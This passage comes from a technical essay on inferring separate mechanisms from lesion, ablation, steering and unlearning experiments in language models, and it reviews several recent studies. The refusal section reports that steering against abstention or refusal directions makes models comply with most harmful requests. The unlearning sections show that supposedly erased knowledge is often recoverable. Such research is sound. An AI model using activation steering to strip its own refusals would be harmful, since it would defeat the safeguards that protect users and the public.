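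Chater also describes a case in which the tasks use the same parts but differ in their backups. A person normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. After an injury to the right hand, the person can pick fruit with the left hand but cannot write. After an injury to the legs, the person can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. An observer who saw only the results might infer that writing uses the hand and fruit picking uses the legs.

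The same thing could happen in a language model if silencing an attention head impairs one behavior while a parallel route preserves the other. To test this, a researcher can suppress the head together with the other components that support the spared behavior. If that behavior fails, the researcher can then restore only the head. If the behavior returns, the head was able to support it all along, and the original dissociation arose because the two behaviors had different backups.

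### Inference to the best explanation

Davies thinks a double dissociation still has value as evidence, even though so many systems can produce one. In his view, neuropsychologists never had a special rule for inferring separate modules from double dissociations. Like other scientists, they compare the available explanations and choose the best. Networks like Plaut's gave them more explanations to compare without refuting the method.

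Bayes' theorem gives one way to make the comparison:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | two routes) / P(result | one route)

To estimate the last term, Davies uses an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow. They trained a network with a single route on regular and irregular words, then made 13,720 copies, removing a random 1 percent of the connections from each. By a strict standard, 126 copies lost irregular verbs but kept regular ones, and one copy did the opposite. The chance that two copies picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore about 1.3 in a million. Davies suggests damaging a network with two routes in the same random way to estimate the other probability.

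The figure holds only if nobody searched for the pair. The full set of 13,720 copies did contain a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations in such a network are just the two tails of a bell curve. Patients with striking dissociations are also more likely to become famous. A steering researcher who searches thousands of heads for the most impressive pair has the same problem, and should compare that pair with the best one found in an equally large search of random interventions.

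Knowing where the lesions are can strengthen the evidence. Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has only two locations and the following invented probabilities of a double dissociation.

| Lesions | One route | Two routes, both spread over the whole brain | Two routes in separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
| In different places | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| In the same place | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

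If all the possibilities for two routes are equally likely and we don't know where the lesions are, the average probability of a double dissociation under two routes is 0.0255, and observing one multiplies the odds in favor of two routes by 25.5. If we know that the lesions are in different places, the average is 0.0505 and the multiplier is 50.5. This justifies Teuber's original requirement, but only if both patients' brains have the same layout. If the two routes were just as likely to have swapped places between patients as not, knowing the locations would leave the multiplier at 25.5. In steering, testing both interventions on the same model guarantees a common layout.

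Even a large multiplier may not make two routes more likely than one. If the earlier evidence favors one route by 100 to 1, multiplying the odds of two routes by 50.5 still leaves one route about twice as likely. The calculation also compares only the theories that someone has thought of, which is a serious limitation given how easily double dissociations misled researchers in Young and colleagues' simulations.

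In studies of reading aloud, one patient, KT, read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47 percent of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90 percent of real words but could not read even simple invented ones. Coltheart and colleagues explain this pattern with two separate routes, one that looks up whole words and one that applies rules for sounding out letters. Plaut and colleagues also propose two routes, one of which passes through a word's meaning, but in their model the direct route can read irregular words as well as invented ones. Both theories can explain the double dissociation, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

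Coltheart and colleagues point to patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read irregular words well. Plaut and colleagues reply that the patients differed before their injuries in how much they relied on meaning to read. Coltheart calls this reply circular because nobody measured the patients' reading before they were injured. A researcher could make that measurement in a language model by recording how much each route contributes on every prompt before intervening. The researcher could then use these records to predict which prompts each intervention should affect. If the predictions fail on new prompts, the theory fails even if the average scores show a double dissociation.

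## Dissociations reported in language models

Researchers can apply hundreds of lesions to one language model and test the effect of each on the same tasks. They can arrange the results in a lesion-by-task matrix, with a row for each suppressed component, a column for each task, and the drop in performance in each cell. If every component serves only its own task, the large drops lie on the diagonal.

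### Reading a lesion-by-task matrix

In this invented example, a researcher ablates three sets of neurons and records the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons ablated | Grammar | Arithmetic | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 25 | 12 |
| Physics | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The largest drop in each row is on the diagonal, so each set matters most for its own task. Finding a crossover also requires comparing numbers down the columns. Ablating the grammar neurons harms grammar more than ablating the arithmetic neurons does (30 against 2) and harms arithmetic less (1 against 25), so these two sets form a crossover. The arithmetic and physics sets do not form one, because ablating the arithmetic neurons harms both tasks more than ablating the physics neurons does. Both lesions might reduce one shared resource, with the arithmetic lesion reducing it more.

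Averages would hide the fact that one of the three pairs shows no crossover. The mean drop is 21.7 points on the diagonal and 3.5 points elsewhere, a sixfold difference.

The value of a matrix also depends on the experiment behind it, mainly on whether the lesions were equally strong, whether any task was near its ceiling or floor, whether one resource could explain the results, and whether the researchers chose the components and tested them on separate data.

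### Four domains in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They grouped the tasks into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each problem was paired with a nearly identical one that had a different answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is".

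They scored every MLP neuron on each task:

score = (activation on the problem − activation on its twin) × gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the logit difference between the two answers changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it distinguishes the two problems and affects the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model.

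The score is only a linear estimate, so they checked it with ablations. They ran the model on a different task and, for each problem, replaced the selected neurons' values with those from the problem's twin. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Its own neurons ablated, its other tasks | Its own neurons ablated, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons ablated, its tasks |
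|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language neurons were the most selective. Ablating them lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and accuracy on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 points.

These figures overstate the harm from losing the neurons' information, because a value from the twin problem also pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tried mean ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The drop within language shrank from 19.6 points to 6.2, and the drop within physical reasoning shrank from 14.9 to 1.8. Ablating each domain's neurons still harmed that domain's tasks more than others.

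Selectivity also depended on the size of the lesion. In the same model, ablating the top 0.05 percent of neurons lowered performance by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points in other domains. Ablating the top 5 percent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively. The domains seem to differ most in their highest-scoring neurons and to share many of the rest.

Another control used GPT-2, a small model that fails the reasoning tasks. The neurons its tasks shared separated language from the other domains, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Their separation in the larger models therefore does not come from the test problems alone. As a further control, Han and colleagues tried to recover the four domains by grouping tasks with similar prompts. The best of these groupings scored 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while grouping tasks by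 shared neurons scored 0.78.

### Which pairs of domains dissociate

A double dissociation involves two domains, but Han and colleagues compare each domain with the average of the other three. For most pairs, these averages are still enough to tell whether there is a double dissociation, if we assume that ablating one domain's neurons never raises another domain's average accuracy.

The average drops in score for formal and social reasoning form a crossover, in which each kind of task loses more points when its own neurons are ablated than when the other kind's are. Ablating neurons chosen for the 37 non-social tasks lowers scores on the social tasks by an average of 3.72 points. Since 20 of those 37 tasks are formal, ablating the formal neurons can lower social scores by an average of at most 3.72 × 37/20, or 6.9 points, while ablating the social neurons lowers them by 7.9. Ablating the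 social neurons can lower formal scores by at most 3.7 points, compared with 32.0 for the formal neurons.

The same reasoning gives a crossover for every pair except physical and social reasoning. Lesioning physical neurons could lower scores on social tasks by up to 15.3 points, almost twice the drop from lesioning social neurons, so the published averages are not enough to tell whether this pair has a crossover. The evidence for social reasoning is also weaker in general. Lesioning social neurons did not harm social tasks significantly more than it harmed other tasks (p = 0.07), or significantly more than lesioning other domains' neurons harmed social tasks (p = 0.15).

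The sets had equal numbers of neurons within each model, but their effects may have differed in strength. Unequal strength alone cannot produce a crossover, so it does not explain the other five pairs. The members of each of those pairs could still share many components in different proportions, as the two sites in Plaut's reading network did. The large losses in other domains after the 5 percent ablation fit this explanation.

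Han and colleagues kept only problems where the intact model got both versions right, so accuracy started at 100%. Some domains may therefore look spared only because accuracy is less sensitive than the logit difference. Selection bias is less of a concern, because the researchers never tested neurons on the task used to choose them. However, some of the tasks are closely related, such as addition written in digits and in words.

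### Formal and functional language

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) found that tasks about the form of language shared only slightly more of the model with each other than with other tasks. The study compared five formal tasks with five functional ones in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Formal tasks, such as forming the plural of an invented word, test whether the model gets the form of language right. Functional tasks use language for something else, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

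For each task, they looked for a circuit, which they defined as the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance. All other connections carried activations from an altered prompt with a different answer. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, whereas Han and colleagues' ablations test necessity.

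Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in two ways. *Overlap* is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. *Cross-task faithfulness* measures how well one task's circuit performs another task:

F = (circuit's score − score on the altered prompt) / (intact model's score − score on the altered prompt)

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
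|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlap between circuits gives little reason to think that formal tasks have a network of their own. Much of that overlap comes from MLP blocks, all of which appear in every circuit. Cross-task faithfulness gives more support for a separation. Formal tasks clustered together when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them.

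The typical formal circuit recovered only 11 percent of the model's performance on another formal task. Two circuits may share components despite a low score, because a circuit that lacks one essential stage may fail completely even if it includes all the others.

The two studies' findings on overlap are closer than they seem. For the top 0.1 percent of neurons, Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 12.9 percent within domains and 3.0 percent between them. For the top 5 percent, they found 14.1 and 10.2 percent, close to Hanna and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.11. A circuit that reproduces most of the model's performance has to include many components of modest importance, and these may be the ones that different tasks share. The comparison is rough because one study counted neurons and the other counted connections, in different models and on mostly different tasks.

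Hanna and colleagues matched their circuits for performance but not for size, which ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 percent of the model's connections. Larger circuits tended to do better on other tasks, but size alone cannot explain why formal and functional circuits each did better on tasks of their own type. A floor effect is the more serious problem, because most cross-task scores are close to zero. As in Han and colleagues' study, the test task played no part in choosing the circuit.

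Hanna and colleagues also criticize AlKhamissi and colleagues' earlier search for a language network. That study picked neurons that responded differently to sentences and lists of nonwords, then set their activations to zero. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Choosing neurons by response size tends to pick these, and zeroing them can damage the whole model. Zeroing the same number of ordinary neurons as a control would be a much weaker lesion.

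### Artificial aphasias

Roll and colleagues lesioned five language models with about 1 billion parameters each, had them write whole answers, and scored the answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia, so the columns of their matrix are symptoms. They lesioned seven kinds of weight matrix, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the MLP blocks (gate, up and down), across the models' layers and at four levels of severity.

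Attention and MLP lesions produced different symptoms on average, but the difference was small. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 percent of answers after attention lesions and 59.4 percent after MLP lesions. The two average profiles, each a vector of 21 symptom rates, were 3.73 percentage points apart, about as far as a profile moves when severity changes by one step. A classifier trained to identify the lesion type from a single lesion's profile was right only about 55 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

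Roll and colleagues list the eight largest differences between MLP and attention lesions, and MLP lesions caused more of the symptom in every case, so these results aren't a double dissociation. They describe attention damage as especially harmful to sound structure and fluency, but one fluency symptom, false starts, was more common after MLP lesions. Damage to a single shared resource could produce this pattern if some symptoms are more sensitive to that damage than others.

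Roll and colleagues compared attention and MLP lesions of similar strength, matching them by answer length or number of symptoms, and the profiles still differed. In two models, they also matched lesions by how much the next-token probabilities and the final activations changed. Chance still strongly affected the profiles of partial lesions. In one model, two random draws of the same lesion gave profiles 13.5 points apart on average, compared with 17.3 points between lesions of the key matrix and lesions of MLP matrices.

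Roll and colleagues compared models with people by scoring speech from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcripts mostly from people with aphasia. The table shows the average rate (%) of the symptoms in each group for stories and other connected text.

| Symptoms | AphasiaBank | Lesioned models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
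| Sound structure | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, leaving the topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

Patients had more trouble with meaning and grammar, while lesioned models mostly repeated themselves or went off topic. The intact models did this almost as often, and the lesions raised the rate by only 1.1 points, averaged over all layers and severities. Most of the difference from patients therefore comes from how these small models write when they always choose the most likely token. To measure the lesions' effect, we have to subtract the intact models' rates.

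Symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. In a smaller sample, 50 of 306 human texts fit a rule for one of the classical aphasia syndromes, but none of the 255 model texts did.

Roll and colleagues also report that symptoms varied with the depth of the lesion. Symptoms of meaning and grammar were concentrated after early lesions, while symptoms of fluency and sound structure peaked after lesions about 60 percent of the way through the model. They scaled each symptom to its own peak, which makes rare symptoms look as prominent as common ones. Symptoms of sound structure occurred at an average rate of only 0.2 percent, so the depth at which they peak is uncertain. Selection is not a problem in this study because the researchers lesioned every kind of matrix, whereas those who studied attention heads searched for the most aphasia-like lesions.

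### Steering abstention and refusal

Researchers can put steering directions in the rows of a matrix in the same way. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, studied two reasons for not answering. A model abstains when it cannot answer reliably, for example because a question has a false premise, and it refuses when answering would be unsafe. They tested whether the two behaviors have independent directions:

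1. They subtracted average activations on answerable questions from those on unanswerable ones. They did this for three kinds of unanswerable question and extracted the main component the results had in common. For refusal, they subtracted activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones.
2. They measured how much the two directions overlapped. The dot product of the unit vectors ranged from 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.68 in Gemma-3-12B.
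3. They steered along each direction at the same layer and strength.
4. They removed the shared component, rescaled what was left to length one, and steered again.

For the abstention direction, the fourth step uses this formula before rescaling:

v′ = v_abs − (v_absᵀ v_ref) v_ref

Steering Llama toward abstention produced a different kind of answer from steering it toward refusal. Lim and colleagues asked the model who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. When steered toward abstention, it said there was no record of such a person. When steered toward refusal, it said it could not provide that information.

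The two directions look separate on this evidence, but steering *against* them gave a different result. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model answered coherently instead of refusing.

| Steering | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Against abstention | 88 | 72 | 100 |
| Against abstention, shared component removed | 87 | 40 | 42 |
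| Against refusal | 84 | 98 | 76 |
| Against refusal, shared component removed | 65 | 54 | 24 |
| Random direction | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Steering against abstention stopped most refusals, even though Lim and colleagues had computed that direction entirely from harmless questions. In Qwen, only half of the answers were harmful, partly because the model sometimes reinterpreted the request as something benign.

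Lim and colleagues do not report how much steering against refusal reduces abstention, which a full matrix would include. In Llama and Gemma, this result could not complete a crossover at this steering strength, because steering against abstention prevented more refusals than steering against refusal did. A single resource, perhaps a general tendency to withhold answers, could therefore explain the results in those models. Consistent with this explanation, steering toward abstention also made the models withhold answers in casual conversation. Llama responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation or context.

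The strengths were equal, but Lim and colleagues had chosen a layer and strength that worked well for abstention, which may have put the refusal direction at a disadvantage. Both behaviors started near their ceilings, but abstention was less robust. A random direction cut abstention on unanswerable questions from 100 percent to between 58 and 80 percent in the three models, but barely affected refusal. The study used only one random direction per model, though it used separate data for finding the directions, choosing the strength and testing the effects.

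### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

Removing the shared component makes the two directions orthogonal, so steering along one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer. Yet steering against the adjusted abstention direction made the models answer 40 to 87 percent of the harmful requests. Lim and colleagues conclude that abstention and refusal are distinct but not "interventionally independent", since changing one also changes the other. They cite Muhammad Aaliyan's earlier finding that the two behaviors have different dominant directions. His finding is compatible with their result because later layers can combine signals from different directions.

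Suppose an activation has a component a along the abstention direction and a component r along the refusal direction, and a later neuron promotes refusal by a × r. (The MLP blocks in Llama multiply pairs of numbers in roughly this way.) If a is 2 and r is 3, the neuron outputs 6. Steering a to 0 reduces the output to 0, although r is still 3. A neuron that added a and r would also respond to both directions, but the effect of changing a would not depend on r.

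Normalization is another source of interaction, because adding a long vector causes it to shrink everything at right angles to that vector. In Llama and Qwen, the steering vector was 65 percent as long as a typical activation. Adding it at right angles to such an activation increases the total length by a factor of √(1 + 0.65²) ≈ 1.19, so normalization shrinks the original components by about 16 percent. A random vector of the same length shrinks them by a similar amount but broke almost no refusals, so normalization is unlikely to be the main explanation here.

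The overlap between two directions is also a poor guide to how much they interact. Lim and colleagues found overlaps of 0.30 in Gemma 2 and 0.32 in Tulu-3-DPO, a model built on Llama 3.1. In both models, removing the shared component left about 95 percent of the abstention direction's length. But the percentage of harmful requests answered under steering fell by 46 points in Gemma 2 and only 12 in Tulu.

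The rescaling in the fourth step further complicates the comparison. In Gemma 3, where the overlap is 0.68, the removal leaves only 73 percent of the abstention direction's length. Rescaling then makes this remainder 36 percent longer than it was in the original steering, so we cannot subtract 42 from 100 and conclude that the shared component accounted for 58 points of the effect.

Later layers can also still turn a change in abstention into a change along the refusal direction after the shared component is removed at one layer. To test for this, a researcher could run the unsteered model on harmful prompts and record the component along each later layer's refusal direction, then steer against abstention on the same prompts while resetting those components to their recorded values. If the logits favored refusal again, the steering must have worked largely through the refusal directions.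 If they still favored answering, it must have affected refusal in some other way.

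## Removing a behavior and rerouting it

Lim and colleagues stopped most refusals by steering against a direction that they had computed from harmless questions. A researcher could make three different claims about a result like this:

- Blocking: the intervention stops one route from producing the behavior.
- Removal: no route produces the behavior while the intervention is on, over a stated range of inputs.
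- Deletion: the model has lost the capacity for the behavior and would not regain it if the intervention ended.

Steering at run time cannot prove that a behavior has been deleted, because switching it off restores the original model exactly. Building the steering into the weights does not prove deletion either. Glass and colleagues saw refusals return after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the edit stayed almost intact.

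Most of the evidence about deletion comes from research on *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or skills and keep the rest. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, sorts the results of unlearning into three levels: suppressed outputs, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting. True forgetting, which has to hold even against someone with full access to the model, corresponds to deletion, and the survey calls it an open challenge. The other two levels do not match blocking and removal. An intervention could achieve removal by closing every route to a behavior while leaving all the underlying knowledge in place.

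### Masking and general damage

A behavior can also seem to disappear because of *masking*, in which the wording changes but the decision does not. Suppose a steered model stops writing "I can't help with that" and instead gives a friendly answer that leaves out everything the user asked for. Counting refusal phrases would show a large drop in refusals, although the model still withholds the information. In rerouting, another path produces the behavior, whereas in masking the original path may still make the decision, with the intervention affecting only how the model expresses it. To detect masking, a researcher has to score the decision separately from the wording, for example by checking whether the answer contains what the user requested.

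General damage removes the behavior by leaving the model unable to do much of anything. It can accompany any of the other possibilities, so finding some damage does not rule them out.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows what five hypotheses predict for six tests. "Removal" here means removal without deletion, and the "control" for relearning is a similar model that never had the behavior. For steering at run time, the researcher has to leave the steering on during retraining, since otherwise the model has nothing to relearn.

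| Test | Rerouting | Masking | General damage | Removal | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts and response formats | Behavior returns in some | Decision persists | Most answers fail | Behavior stays absent | Behavior stays absent |
| Unrelated abilities | Intact | Intact | Impaired | Intact | Intact |
| Reading the suppressed information in later layers | Usually possible | Possible | Harder, like other information | Sometimes possible | No easier than in the control |
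| Suppressing suspected alternative routes too | Remaining behavior falls | Decision persists unless they carry it | Falls as much with matched random components | No further change | No further change |
| Reinstating the signal downstream | Full behavior returns | Old wording returns | Little returns | Behavior returns | Little returns |
| Relearning | Faster than control | Faster than control | Unclear | Usually faster than control | No faster than control |

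New formats and joint suppression do most to separate rerouting from removal. Reinstating the signal and relearning do most to separate removal from deletion.

### New prompts and response formats

One simple way to test a new format is to ask the question in another language. According to *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), knowledge erased in one language often remains accessible through others. Interventions in late layers failed to erase the knowledge, and interventions in early layers ruined the models' ability to handle several languages. The paper's method targets layers that represent content similarly across languages. With training on three languages, the erasure carried over to as many as twelve.

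This suggests that suppressing a behavior late in the model may block only one way of expressing it. A set of new formats should therefore include other languages, multiple-choice questions, longer conversations and tasks that require the behavior as an intermediate step.

The main objection to this test is that failing to elicit a behavior does not prove its absence. Suppose the behavior occurs on 1 percent of prompts in some format. The chance of missing it in 300 random prompts of that format is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If the behavior never appears in 300 prompts, that is fair evidence that its rate is below 1 percent for prompts drawn in the same way, but not for formats the researcher never tried.

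### Unrelated abilities

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made two 3-billion-parameter models unlearn facts about celebrities. One method, gradient ascent, trains a model to make the right answers less likely. It cut Llama-3.2's accuracy on the target facts from 92 percent to 0, but accuracy on facts the researchers wanted to keep also fell, from 89 to 58 percent. A variant that also trained the model on the facts to keep left that accuracy at 81 percent. Part of gradient ascent's effect was therefore damage to neighboring knowledge.

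However, the damaged model had not lost the target facts. After Yang and colleagues retrained it on a tenth of them, it answered correctly on 68 percent of the rest. So failing a test of unrelated abilities shows that a model is damaged, but the damage may not account for all of its failure on the target facts.

A passed test can mislead too if the abilities are too remote. The most informative ones resemble the target without being part of it.

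### Information that a model contains but does not use

Researchers often look for suppressed information by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) trained models to forget skills by fine-tuning them on random labels. Probes could predict the right answers from the models' hidden states about as well after the fine-tuning as before.

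A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their method takes four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses, and repeat with new probes until none does clearly better than always guessing the most common label.
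3. Measure how well the model now predicts words.
4. Compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing. Removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0 percent before and 94.2 percent after. Even when Elazar and colleagues hid the word being predicted, which makes the task much harder, the removal lowered accuracy by less than a point. With the word visible, removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 89.7. Across six properties, how well a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much removing it affected BERT's accuracy.

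The method can also cause general damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the original procedure with mean projection. The original procedure removed up to 779 directions, which must overlap because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. Mean projection removes one direction per label. That direction is the difference between the average activation for the label and the average for all the others. The table shows word-prediction accuracy (%), which was 94.1 before any removal.

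| Information removed | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more harm than the original method did, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the information. With mean projection, removing the target information always did more harm than removing random directions, although the effects were much smaller than in the original experiments. BERT seems to use these properties, but most of the original damage probably had other causes.

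This criticism applies less to the finding about phrase boundaries, because Elazar and colleagues removed only 36 directions there, and neither those nor 36 random ones did any real harm. For steering, this means that a probe can succeed in later layers whether the behavior was removed or rerouted.

### Information that returns in later layers

Removing information from one layer may not keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still detect them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The activations still encoded which word it was, so later layers could probably recompute that "ran" is a verb.

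Linear methods also fail to remove information that is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. No linear probe can read whether they match, because neither number alone gives any information about it. But if a neuron in the next layer computes a × b, its output is 1 when they match and −1 when they do not, and a linear probe can read that. Directional ablation is also linear, so applying it at every layer keeps the chosen direction empty but does not prevent the information from reappearing along another one.

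A failed readout can be just as misleading. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared three versions of a model: one trained on facts about invented authors, one that never saw the target facts, and one that had unlearned them. They copied activations from the unlearned model into the fully trained one, a layer at a time, and measured how much the log probability of the right answer fell. Then they did the same with activations from the model that had never seen the facts. For each layer:

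erased share = fall with the unlearned model's activations / fall with the never-trained model's activations

They limit the result to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers that encode the fact, giving more weight to layers where the never-trained model's activations do more harm. In one example, where the answer was "historical fiction", the two falls at layer 13 were 0.299 and 1.299, so the erased share was 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21, so most of the knowledge remained.

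The logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into token scores, gave the opposite result, with an erased share of 0.80. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that a fixed readout missed it, although the fully trained model's later layers could still use it.

To see which measure to trust, Lee and colleagues tested 30 models that had learned the target facts and 30 that had not. Given one model of each kind, patching ranked them correctly 97 percent of the time, the logit lens 93 percent, and a measure of overall activation similarity only 65 percent. The last result is a reason for caution about *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), which found that unlearning barely changed activations in the first two-thirds of the layers and concluded that the encoding of the knowledge was largely intact. The conclusion may be right, but a small change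 in a long vector could still remove one fact.

Patching shows only that the *original* model's later layers can use what the unlearned model computes. The unlearned model's own later layers may no longer be able to use it, so a low score is good evidence against deletion but weaker evidence against removal.

The choice of questions also matters. In a model trained to unlearn by answering "I don't know", the average score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other kind, including those about names and book titles. This looks like masking for everything except the yes-or-no questions, of which there were only 21.

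### Suppressing suspected alternative routes

If a behavior survives by another route, suppressing that route as well should reduce the behavior further. Ahmad and colleagues found an effect of this kind in models where two neurons carried most of the signal about whether a statement was true. Disturbing both neurons changed later components more than disturbing either one alone. At low doses, the change was larger than the two separate effects combined. They attribute the excess to the signal that one neuron still carries when only the other is disturbed.

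Joint suppression can fail to reveal a route if the intervention works by adding something that opposes the behavior. Yang and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate how much the neuron raised or lowered the probability of the target facts. After unlearning, most neurons that had supported the facts still did, while the influence of neurons opposing them had grown considerably more. They call the new opponents "spurious unlearning neurons". Suppressing more supporters in such a model would reduce the behavior further, but its absence would still depend on the opponents. A researcher should therefore also test the model with the opponents silenced. Yang and colleagues' estimates, like Han and colleagues' neuron scores, need to be checked by ablation.

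The most serious objection to joint suppression is that two lesions do more damage than one, so the test needs many matched random controls. The result is also harder to interpret because the second component may have opposed the behavior before the first lesion.

### Reinstating the signal

If a behavior disappeared because later layers lack a particular signal, supplying that signal should restore the behavior. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing grammatical information from BERT, attaching the correct label to each altered activation, and retraining the output step to use the labels.

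| Information removed | Accuracy after removal | With the label restored |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Fine parts of speech | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 61.9% | 97.3% |

Accuracy on grammatical relations remained about 20 points below the original 94.1 percent, so the removal had destroyed something besides the target. The retraining and the extra information exaggerate the apparently full or nearly full recoveries in the other two rows. The same labels and retraining raised an undamaged BERT's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

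Without retraining the model, a steering researcher can ablate a direction and, during the same run, restore its signal at one later layer. The restored signal is the component along that direction, recorded from a normal run on the same prompt. If the behavior returns, it was lost because that signal was missing, not because the ablation caused general damage.

This test is easy to overinterpret, though. Run-time steering leaves every weight intact, so restoring the *entire* later activation at every token must bring the behavior back, whatever the steering did. Even restoring a single component may produce the behavior by activating a dormant route. The test is most useful for edits to the weights, where it can show whether the later layers still respond. If the same signal has no effect in a model that never had the behavior, the response must depend on something the edited model learned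 and kept.

### Relearning

Bullinaria cites Hinton and Sejnowski's 1986 work on Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, as evidence that a damaged network can relearn quickly using the information that remains. Their network also improved on items they had left out of the retraining. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Hinton and David Plaut reported a similar effect when later learning, rather than damage, had disrupted a set of associations. Rehearsing a few of the old associations restored the rest.

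This happens because each weight helps store many items. If later training shifts the weights in a way that harms all the old items at once, correcting a few of them pushes the weights back and helps the others. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found evidence of a shared shift in a modern language model, OLMo 2 1B, which seemed to forget old facts while learning new ones. Removing one direction from each change to the weights kept recall of the old facts close to the 87 percent measured before this training, while removing a random direction made no difference. The removed direction also carried part of the new learning, so the edit removed some of that too.

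If a model recovers items that were not in the retraining data, that is better evidence of hidden knowledge than fast recovery alone, because the model cannot have learned those items from that data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several unlearning methods for hidden knowledge. Where unlearning had preserved the model's other abilities, the tests recovered at least 88 percent of its accuracy before unlearning on knowledge from its original training.

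Yang and colleagues' results are more mixed. After two models were retrained on a tenth of the target facts, their accuracy on the rest ranged from 18 to 68 percent across six existing unlearning methods. Yang and colleagues had set unlearning to stop at 33 percent accuracy, the level of random guessing. Scores well above that level are clear signs of hidden knowledge, but a score of 18 percent is not.

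### Is fast relearning new learning?

A model that quickly relearns a removed behavior may have retained some of it, or may just be a good learner. The only way to tell is to give the same training to a similar model that never had the behavior. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. Unlearning had reduced accuracy on certain images to about 50 percent, and further training on other images raised it to nearly 100 percent. A classifier trained from scratch without the target images stayed at 50 percent, so the recovery cannot have been ordinary generalization.

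Lee and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models. They trained the unlearned models and a model that had never seen the target facts on those facts for a single pass. The unlearned models improved far more on measures of the text they generated.

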